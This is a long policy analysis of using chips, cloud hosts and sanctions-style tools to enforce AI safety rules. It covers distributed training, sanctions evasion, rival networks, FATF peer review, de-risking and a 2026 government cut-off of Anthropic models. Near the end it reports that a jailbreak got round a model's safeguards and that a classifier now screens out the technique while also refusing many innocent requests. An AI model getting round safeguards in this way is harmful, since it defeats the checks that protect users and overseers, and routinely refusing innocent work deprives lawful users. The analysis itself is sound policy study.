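A developer that has only scattered chips has to make them work together. Large companies can already do this across their own data centres, as Google did in 2023 to train its first Gemini Ultra model and OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Both used fast private links, which only a few companies can build and which a host would certainly notice, so this method is not much help to a developer in hiding.

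Training over the ordinary internet, across unrelated hosts, is much further behind. A common estimate of a training run's size is six operations (FLOP) per weight per token (a short piece of text). INTELLECT-1, finished in late 2024, had 10 billion weights and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In early 2026 the Covenant project used volunteers' machines to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That exceeds the EU's guide figure of 10²³ for a general-purpose model, but is a twentieth of its systemic-risk threshold and about a two-hundredth of the American one.

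Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest runs of this kind had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that pace it would reach 10²⁵ in 2027. Covenant used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about sixteen months earlier, and at that slower pace runs would reach 10²⁵ in about 2028. Two projects are weak evidence of a trend, and private efforts may be ahead of public ones.

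Chip Briefing's *Weekly* argues that distributed training matters for export control because it affects whether a stock of chips can be pooled for frontier training. The 1.5 gigawatts of chips that SemiAnalysis counts in China are spread across many buildings and owners. Today most of those chips can run models or train modest ones. If pooling improves, they could do far more without anyone smuggling in more.

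### How far this carries over to safety rules

A leading American developer would find it much harder than a sanctioned state to get round a cut-off. Iran and Russia have their own banks, their own territory and large trading partners that reject the sanctions. Anthropic and OpenAI have offices, investors, customers and thousands of employees, and any of those employees could report an evasion. Their computing contracts run to tens of billions of dollars and appear in securities filings. Neither company could quietly move work that needs 100,000 chips to a shell company in another country, and a court could fine the company or jail its managers if it tried. Against such a developer, a cloud cut-off is useful mainly because it is fast.

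The routes that worked for Iran and Russia also required a country willing to ignore the evasion. For AI safety, that would be a country with plenty of chips and no similar rule. The United States could threaten to withhold future chips from that country's hosts if they served a banned developer, as the November rule does for hosts that serve Chinese companies. But the law behind that rule is meant to protect national security and foreign policy. Using it against a French developer that had skipped a safety test would stretch it considerably, and France would probably resist. Secondary sanctions on Iran worked best when the EU wanted the same outcome.

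A developer that intends to break the rules is harder to stop, because it may need far less compute than in the cases above. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be a small order for any large neocloud. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for a dangerous purpose needs even fewer chips, possibly a single server, and a host would see nothing unusual in such an order. The sanctions and chip records offer little encouragement, because in both the authorities knew whom they were looking for and the target still got a good part of what it wanted.

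The cost of evasion also differs. Russia pays more for controlled goods on every shipment, so the cost adds up year after year. A developer pays to hide a training run once, and then has a model that it can copy and that a later cut-off can't take away. Hosts can still refuse to supply the large amounts of compute a developer would need to sell the model to millions of people, but a developer that only uses the model itself or publishes the weights won't need that much.

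A safety regulator gains from a year's delay only if it uses the time, for example to test the model, get a court order or warn the people who would have to defend against it. By contrast, denying chips to a rival state may be worthwhile even if it only keeps the rival a year behind. Secondary sanctions in 2024 disrupted Russian payments for some months before traders adapted. A developer that loses its host today might need a similar time to find 50,000 available chips, because neoclouds have sold almost all their capacity. That delay will shrink when chips are easier to find.

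## Rival networks built in response

Front companies moved Iranian money through New York by hiding who owned it. This is evasion, in which a target covertly keeps using the existing network. In fragmentation, a target, or a government that fears becoming one, builds its own network and stops needing the old one. A government that controls a hub can recover from evasion by checking customers more carefully, because the money or the training run still passes through companies it supervises. It can no longer watch customers or cut them off once they move to a rival network.

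### Europe's channel to Iran

When Donald Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU wanted its companies to keep trading there. It first tried to protect them by adding the restored sanctions to its blocking statute that August. The statute is a 1996 regulation written against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to comply with the American measures it lists, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for their losses.

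Large companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its contract to develop part of the South Pars gas field. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of the company's financing, and losing them would have hurt it more than any penalty under the blocking statute.

In a German case closer to cloud computing, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, in November 2018. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may cancel without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it was not. The court also told German judges to weigh Telekom's potential losses, since its group earned about half its revenue in the United States. A European cloud company that depends on American chips could make a similar argument.

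Britain, France and Germany also built a payment channel, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), founded in Paris in January 2019. If a German company sells medicine to Iran while a French company buys Iranian pistachios, the French importer pays the German exporter in euros, and a partner company in Tehran has the Iranian buyer of the medicine pay the pistachio grower in rials. The two sales then require no dollars or cross-border payments.

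INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for about €500,000 of medical goods. Its owners, by then ten European states, closed it in early 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it. A deeper problem was that its method needed trade in both directions, and Europe had stopped buying oil, Iran's main export. It also covered only food and medicine, which American law already allowed, and most companies that might have used it had American business to protect. The EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €18 billion in 2018 to about €5 billion in 2019.

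### Russia's and China's payment systems

Russia's central bank began building SPFS, a messaging system like SWIFT, in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed disconnecting Russian banks. It works well inside Russia, where the central bank has required banks to use domestic systems for domestic transfers since October 2023. It has had much less success abroad. By 2025 it had fewer than 600 users, including fewer than 200 foreign ones from about two dozen countries. The central bank publishes little about the value of cross-border payments that use SPFS.

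Western governments have also made it risky to join SPFS, Russia's financial messaging network. In June 2024 the EU forbade European companies outside Russia to connect to it, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions. A rival payment network needs foreign members, so its opponents can slow its growth by threatening those members one at a time.

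China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, clears payments in yuan, as CHIPS clears dollars in New York. By late 2025 it had about 190 direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and more than 1,500 indirect ones, which connect through a direct participant. It processed about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, up 43 percent from 2023, and grew far more slowly in 2025. Spread over 250 working days, the 2024 total is about 0.7 trillion yuan a day, or nearly $100 billion. CHIPS clears roughly $2 trillion a day, about twenty times as much.

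CIPS doesn't fully replace SWIFT, because many indirect participants still send their instructions over SWIFT. Chinese banks also need dollars for the rest of their business, so when Washington threatened foreign banks over Russia's military trade in 2024, many refused Russian payments they could have cleared in yuan without going through New York.

### The dollar's share

The dollar's share of central banks' foreign-exchange reserves has fallen from about 71 percent in 1999 to about 57 percent in 2025, but this is weak evidence that sanctions are driving countries away from the dollar. The decline began long before the sanctions on Russia, and much of the recent drop came from the dollar losing value against other currencies.

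Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell found in 2022 that only a quarter of the shift out of dollar reserves since 1999 had gone into the yuan. The rest went into currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars, whose governments usually join American sanctions, so fear of sanctions explains little of it. Gold gives better evidence that sanctions fragment the financial system. In a later paper, the same economists found that countries under Western sanctions tended to raise the share of their reserves held in gold, which a government can store at home.

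Sanctions have pushed Russia, Iran and to some extent China into other payment channels, while most other countries have kept using the dollar. China settled almost none of its cross-border payments in yuan before 2010 and about half of them by 2024. Worldwide, the yuan accounted for only about 3 percent of payments sent over SWIFT in 2025, and the dollar for about half.

### Europe's clouds

European governments fear that Washington could use American cloud companies as it has used New York's banks, and the International Criminal Court's dispute with Microsoft in 2025 sharpened that fear. American companies have responded with "sovereign" versions of their services. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, with a separate German company and staff who live in the EU, but American courts can still give orders to Amazon, which owns it. In 2025 a legal director at Microsoft France told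 the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that customers' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

Other services put a European company in charge. The defence group Thales runs a cloud in France on Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini run one on Microsoft's. These operators could refuse an American order to close an account, but Google or Microsoft could still stop supplying updates.

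The share of the EU cloud market held by wholly European companies, such as OVHcloud, fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not changed since, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three American companies hold over 70 percent. The Commission's reasons for proposing the regulation include the risk that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt services.

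The proposal aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It would also grade cloud services by how free they are of foreign control and require member states to decide which public services need which grade. Private AI developers could still rent from Microsoft.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) described the bill as still in progress on 18 November, with support from several European groups and objections from mostly non-European ones. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the objections of CCIA, the technology trade association. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) make the opposite complaint, that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign companies as an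 information-security risk.

The EU also plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that would rent accelerators to companies, researchers and public bodies. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced accelerators each and three at least 100,000. All seven together would have at least 600,000. If each chip matched Nvidia's B200, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, which is 7 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and less than OpenAI alone used at the time.

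None of these sites exists yet. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, originally set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moves this to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, so that member states can finish committing their money. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), the sites should start work within 18 months of selection in early 2027, which means about the second half of 2028.

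The AI gigafactories would also start small. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* explains that each site would be built in two phases, with the smaller ones needing only a third of their final chips in the first. The EU offers about €1 billion for the first phase and up to €4 billion for the second, and member states would match both amounts. Open Future points out that only the first billion is secure, because the rest depends on an EU budget that governments have not agreed on. Private investors are expected to supply at least €20 billion, which would bring the total to about €30 billion.

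The EU has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories with chips. Washington could not order a European operator to disconnect a customer, but it could refuse to license the operator's next shipment of chips. The gigafactories would therefore shift Europe's dependence from American cloud companies to American chip companies.

### China's chips

China has its own large cloud companies, so it depends on foreign suppliers mainly for chips. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards sold in the country in 2025. Huawei made about half of the Chinese cards. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards, or 55 percent of the total. In December 2025 the brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's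 share to fall to 8 percent in 2026 and Huawei's to reach about half, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025).

Chinese companies make weaker chips than Nvidia, so unit counts overstate their share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

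The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and Chinese factories cannot yet replace it. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggling gave Huawei ten times as much foreign memory as China will make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

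Software is a second obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Switching to domestic chips is easier for running finished models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese companies now run strong open models on chips from Huawei and Cambricon and have started training some models on domestic chips.

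By these measures the substitution looks weak, but a developer needs only enough chips for one training run to escape a safety rule, not an output to match Nvidia's. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 100,000 H100s for a month, and Huawei's 2026 production equals nearly nine clusters of that size on paper. Real clusters would be slower and smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

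About 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting Chinese chips, and 72 percent in the United States. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could make up a third of the Chinese total. If so, much of China's separate capacity came from smuggling, and the new controls threaten that supply.

Hugging Face says American controls and the move to domestic chips are correlated, but the controls may not have caused the move, since China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that in 2026, after Washington reopened sales of the H200, Beijing waited several months before letting companies order it, and then only for certain institutions and uses. Offering a target access again may not bring it back once its government has decided that dependence is dangerous.

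Selling chips to keep China dependent also adds to its computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. A government that cares most about holding back a rival would refuse the sale, while one more concerned with halting dangerous training runs might prefer to keep Chinese labs renting abroad, for the reason Patel and colleagues gave.

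On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use the model through a website or app, and technology that is already public, including open-source releases, would be exempt. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

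The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the draft regulates where technology goes and does not require safety tests. If it becomes law, a data centre in a third country could need American permission for its chips and Chinese permission for a model it runs on them.

### How Malaysia and Singapore answered

The November rule put the most pressure on countries that host data centres but do not make advanced chips. Malaysia had a lot to lose. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some projects depended on demand from Chinese companies.

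The Malaysian government chose to comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November that they should follow the American restrictions. His ministry asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that within a week the government was also preparing a warning about companies on the American blacklist.

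Malaysia then found that it could not enforce the rule alone. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that Johari told parliament the authorities lacked proper records of who buys the chips, and that he asked the United States for the importers' names.

Singapore took a similar position. Two ministries said they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). The government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, 2026).

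These responses are only weeks old, and governments may comply now while looking for other suppliers. But they have no obvious alternative to Nvidia, since Huawei can't supply enough chips even for China.

### Joining a network and building a data centre

The table compares how far each rival has got.

| Rival | What it would replace | Begun | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSTEX | Ordinary payments to and from Iran | 2019 | One transaction; closed in 2023 |
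| SPFS | SWIFT | 2014 | Fewer than 200 foreign users, against about 11,000 institutions on SWIFT |
| CIPS | Dollar clearing in New York | 2015 | About a twentieth of CHIPS's daily value |
| European cloud companies | American clouds in the EU | Long established | 15 percent of the EU market, down from 29 percent in 2017 |
| AI gigafactories | American AI compute rented by Europeans | 2026 | None built; the plan equals about 7 percent of the world's 2025 compute |
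| Huawei's accelerators | Nvidia's | 2019 | Under 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, by computing power |

Payment networks grow slowly because each bank waits for the others to join. A bank in Istanbul can use CIPS, China's yuan payment system, to pay a supplier in Hanoi only if the supplier's bank is reachable through it and the supplier wants yuan. Even though China is the largest trading nation, CIPS has taken a decade to reach a twentieth of the volume cleared in New York.

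Cloud companies are much easier to replace than SWIFT, at least for a developer with money, electricity and chips, because a data centre is useful to its owner as soon as it opens, even if no one else uses it. xAI, for example, did not need other customers to join it when it built Colossus 1. A developer can also move one job to its own data centre and leave the rest where they are.

Chips are harder to replace than data centres, because making them requires advanced factories, foreign machines and specialised memory. Europe can build its own data centres within a few years but plans to fill them with American accelerators. China has spent heavily on chips for years and still trails Nvidia by a wide margin. A government therefore has more lasting power over foreign developers through the supply of chips than through the cloud companies that rent them out.

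Rival networks threaten safety rules only in part, because the EU could put the same duties on European hosts. A rival network defeats a safety rule only if its government has no such rule, whereas export controls are weakened whichever one the target moves to.

### How bank rules spread

Supporters of cloud enforcement propose a common standard to address fragmentation, so that customers could not escape the rules by changing hosts. Egan and Heim took their model from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF has no power to make law, but it got almost every country to adopt similar bank rules in three steps.

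The Financial Action Task Force first wrote a standard. In 1990 it published forty recommendations, under which governments should make banks identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. It has revised them several times, and more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them.

Members of the Financial Action Task Force later began to inspect each other. A team of officials from other countries reads a country's laws and interviews its police, regulators and banks. The team grades the country on each of the forty recommendations and on eleven measures of whether the system works in practice. All the members then debate the report before publication, so a government cannot suppress a bad result without the other members knowing.

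As a last step, the FATF gave its inspections force in 2000 by starting to publish the names of countries that did not cooperate. It named 23 in two years, and all of them had done enough to leave the list by 2006. Today a country with serious weaknesses agrees to a reform plan and stays on a "grey list" until it has carried the plan out. The FATF calls for stronger measures against countries on its "black list", currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

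The Financial Action Task Force cannot fine anyone, but banks abroad treat customers from a listed country as riskier, ask them more questions and sometimes drop them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. A government that resists therefore tends to lose foreign capital, even if no other government punishes it.

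Peer review has spread customer checks across the world, but most countries still apply them poorly. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that 76 percent of countries had adequate laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. However, 97 percent of the 120 countries it had assessed got low or moderate marks for how well banks and other firms prevented money laundering.

### Could the Manchester Compact do the same?

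The nearest current proposal for AI comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

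The G20 is a good place to start because it includes the United States, China and the EU, which together have most of the world's AI compute and leading developers. The FATF also gained from admitting rivals. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007, and the FATF did not suspend Russia until 2023.

But the four aims are too general for an inspector to grade. An equivalent of the FATF would need a rule that a country either follows or breaks, such as one requiring hosts to identify every customer using more than a set number of chips and ask for proof of a safety notice. None of the four aims concerns data centres directly. The United States has no federal AI safety law for reviewers to examine, only laws in a few states. Governments also agree less about AI than about money laundering, as Heim and colleagues warned.

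The compact would also need a penalty that works without a treaty court, and chip sales could provide one. If Nvidia and its competitors treated data centres in a listed country as high-risk customers, that country would lose investment quickly, and Malaysia's response suggests it would give way. But the United States already uses this pressure to enforce export controls. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation on the export rules and said the country could help shape a standard for trusted data centres. If a safety standard grew out of that one, China would have little reason to join and could reasonably see the listing as another way to deny it chips.

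A compact could also be slow to act. The FATF wrote its first standard in under a year but took another ten to name the first countries with lax controls. At that pace, a compact that opened in 2027 would list its first lax host in 2038. It might go faster by copying the FATF's procedures, but its inspectors would still need records, and Malaysia doesn't yet know who has bought its chips.

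## Cutting off more than the rule requires

Banks that grow wary of a grey-listed country also turn away people and companies there that have broken no rule. Bankers call this de-risking. It is a form of over-compliance, which means refusing lawful customers to avoid the risk of a penalty. This can happen without malice or prejudice when the penalty is far larger than the fee the bank would earn from the customer.

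### Why a bank turns away a lawful customer

Suppose a charity that runs clinics in Yemen asks a New York bank for an account. The bank would earn $2,000 a year from it. Sanctions law allows medical aid, but a payment might end up with the Houthi movement, which is on the sanctions list, and the bank thinks that would cost it $100 million in fines, lawyers and lost business. The account is worth having only if:

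yearly fee − cost of extra checks > chance of a violation that year × cost of a violation

Even if the checks cost nothing, the bank makes money on the charity only if the chance of a penalty is below $2,000 ÷ $100,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. Hardly any compliance officer could show that a risk in Yemen is that small. If the checks cost $3,000 a year, the bank loses money on the charity even at zero risk. This calculation leaves out the effect on patients at the clinics.

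Past cases have taught banks to expect large penalties. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving billions of dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay $8.97 billion. New York's financial regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars for a year. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. It had left some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A regulator also capped the size of its American retail business.

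BNP's staff had hidden their clients' names and TD had neglected its controls for years, so neither was an honest bank fooled by one customer. For an innocent breach of sanctions in 2025, the Treasury's maximum civil penalty per violation was about $378,000 or twice the value of the payment, whichever was larger. With a $378,000 penalty, the bank in the example could accept a risk of about 1 in 190. Much over-compliance therefore comes from banks that cannot tell in advance whether a prosecutor would see a mistake as innocent.

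### What banks gave up

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent-banking relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Countries with weak controls on illicit money lost more of these relationships. Fear of fines was one of several causes, and another was that some of the accounts were no longer profitable.

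Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz isolated the effect better by using confidential records of relationships that correspondent banks had ended over financial-crime rules. They followed companies in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost a correspondent this way. The companies exported less, made up only part of the loss with sales at home, and employed fewer people. Crozet and Hinz found a similar effect on trade with Russia after 2014. They estimated that the United States, the EU and their partners lost $42 billion of exports by the end of 2015, mostly in goods that Russia's counter-embargo did not cover. They found evidence in French customs data that banks withdrawing trade finance was an important reason.

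Charities and money-transfer firms earn banks small fees and send money to risky places, so the formula predicts that banks will drop them early. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, published a survey of 305 American charities that work abroad. Two thirds had trouble with their banks, mostly delayed transfers, and about 6 percent had lost accounts. About 42 percent had at times carried cash instead, which no bank can monitor. A World Bank survey for the G20 in 2015 found that 28 percent of the money-transfer firms that replied, and 45 percent of their agents, could no longer get bank accounts. In both surveys, organizations with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

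Over-compliance also affects what banks tell the government. The economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that faces a fine for failing to report a launderer and pays almost nothing for reporting an honest customer. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious, until the reports no longer help investigators choose whom to pursue. American banks file millions of reports each year, and investigators seem to follow up on few of them, which fits the model. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report.

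### The same sum for a host

A cloud provider's calculation could look much like the bank's. A customer that rents 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the export rule of November 2026, pays about $13 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. If a fifth of that is profit, the provider earns $2.7 million. Suppose that a provider caught serving a forbidden company would lose access to the next generation of chips, and with it $5 billion. It would then do best to refuse any customer with more than about a 1 in 1,900 chance of having a hidden parent company in Beijing, which would exclude many honest firms in Singapore.

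Providers have little financial reason to cut off their largest customers, because a fine as small as New York's is negligible to Amazon compared with Anthropic's business. A badly designed scheme could lead providers to cut off small, lawful customers while leaving leading developers alone.

Software companies have already over-complied with sanctions. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Microsoft restored them within about a week, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

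### The order of 12 June 2026

The largest interruption of this kind in AI began with Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

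Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about the flaw the same day. A source gave Reuters a similar account of Jassy's role, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Arab News, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

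Amazon has not confirmed the conversations. Nobody has shown that Jassy wanted the models withdrawn, and the call reportedly covered the hacking skills of other companies' models too. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report. Amazon spoke up about Anthropic's faults even though its large stake in the company gave it a motive to keep quiet. However, its findings came from testing a finished model, which any user could have done, and not from its records as a cloud provider.

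The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California, but not American citizens or permanent residents.

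Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, which resells Anthropic's models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The models became unavailable there too. A software company in Ohio with no foreign staff therefore lost a service that the order allowed it to use.

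This differs from de-risking in one respect: a bank knows who its customers are and drops some because further checks are not worth the money, whereas Anthropic could not have told permitted users from prohibited ones that evening, however much it spent. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose by putting pressure on the government. Even so, a company that faced criminal penalties for each wrong user had good reason to refuse access when in doubt.

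Some weeks earlier, officials suspected a South Korean telecommunications firm of ties to China and asked Anthropic to end the firm's access to Mythos. Anthropic did so quickly, according to Herrera and Nolan, and no other customer lost access. A company can easily carry out an order precisely when it names a customer, but when the order describes a category of people, the company can only be as precise as its records allow. Identity checks, which privacy groups oppose, would therefore have made the June cut-off much narrower. They would have had to cover each employee who used a company's account, because the account does not show their nationalities.

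### Whether using a model is an export

The government argued that the jailbreak opened up dangerous hacking skills. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor flaws. In its later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, thought the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders ask. The letter contained no details, and many suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a contract dispute.

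Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions the letter cited as legal authority. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company, without public notice, that a sale needs a licence because the item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that such letters usually concern particular buyers of chips or chip-making equipment in China. This letter applied to all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons.

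It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release. The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct its source code.

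Rozenshtein found the order more defensible. The weights are clearly technology, and answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might be too. But a control on weights would have applied only to Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company needed to fix the problem. A control on dangerous answers would not justify blocking harmless ones unless the filters had failed. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" because it gave no test that Anthropic or any other developer could apply.

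Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but the order ended before any court settled these questions. Bank customers rarely bring such suits, because banks usually close accounts under their contracts and there is no government order to challenge.

### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, including foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. The list had more than 100 members, all American companies and agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)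 called the administration's approach "volatile".

In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and a share of its computing power for testing them. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller program that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic sets these filters to refuse many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. This applies the bank's reasoning to single questions instead of whole accounts, and it may be justified when answering the wrong request could help someone attack a power grid.

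The caution spread to OpenAI, which had received no such order. At the administration's request, it limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

### How well exemptions worked in finance

Sanctions officials have tried to limit over-compliance by telling banks what they may still do. An exemption removes an activity, such as medical aid, from the rule. A general licence is a published permission that anyone may use without applying. A safe harbour protects a company from punishment if it followed stated steps.

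Exemptions have disappointed aid workers. After the Taliban took Afghanistan in August 2021, the Treasury issued a series of general licences for aid, and by February 2022 they allowed nearly all commercial dealings with the country. The UN Security Council exempted aid to Afghanistan in December 2021 and extended the exemption to almost all its asset freezes a year later. Yet foreign banks remained so reluctant to send money there that the UN flew in banknotes, at least $2.9 billion by the start of 2024, according to the American government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. The collapse of normal central banking in Kabul was part of the reason, but the formula also explains much of the reluctance, because an exemption lowers the chance of a violation but the bank must still pay to prove that each payment qualifies.

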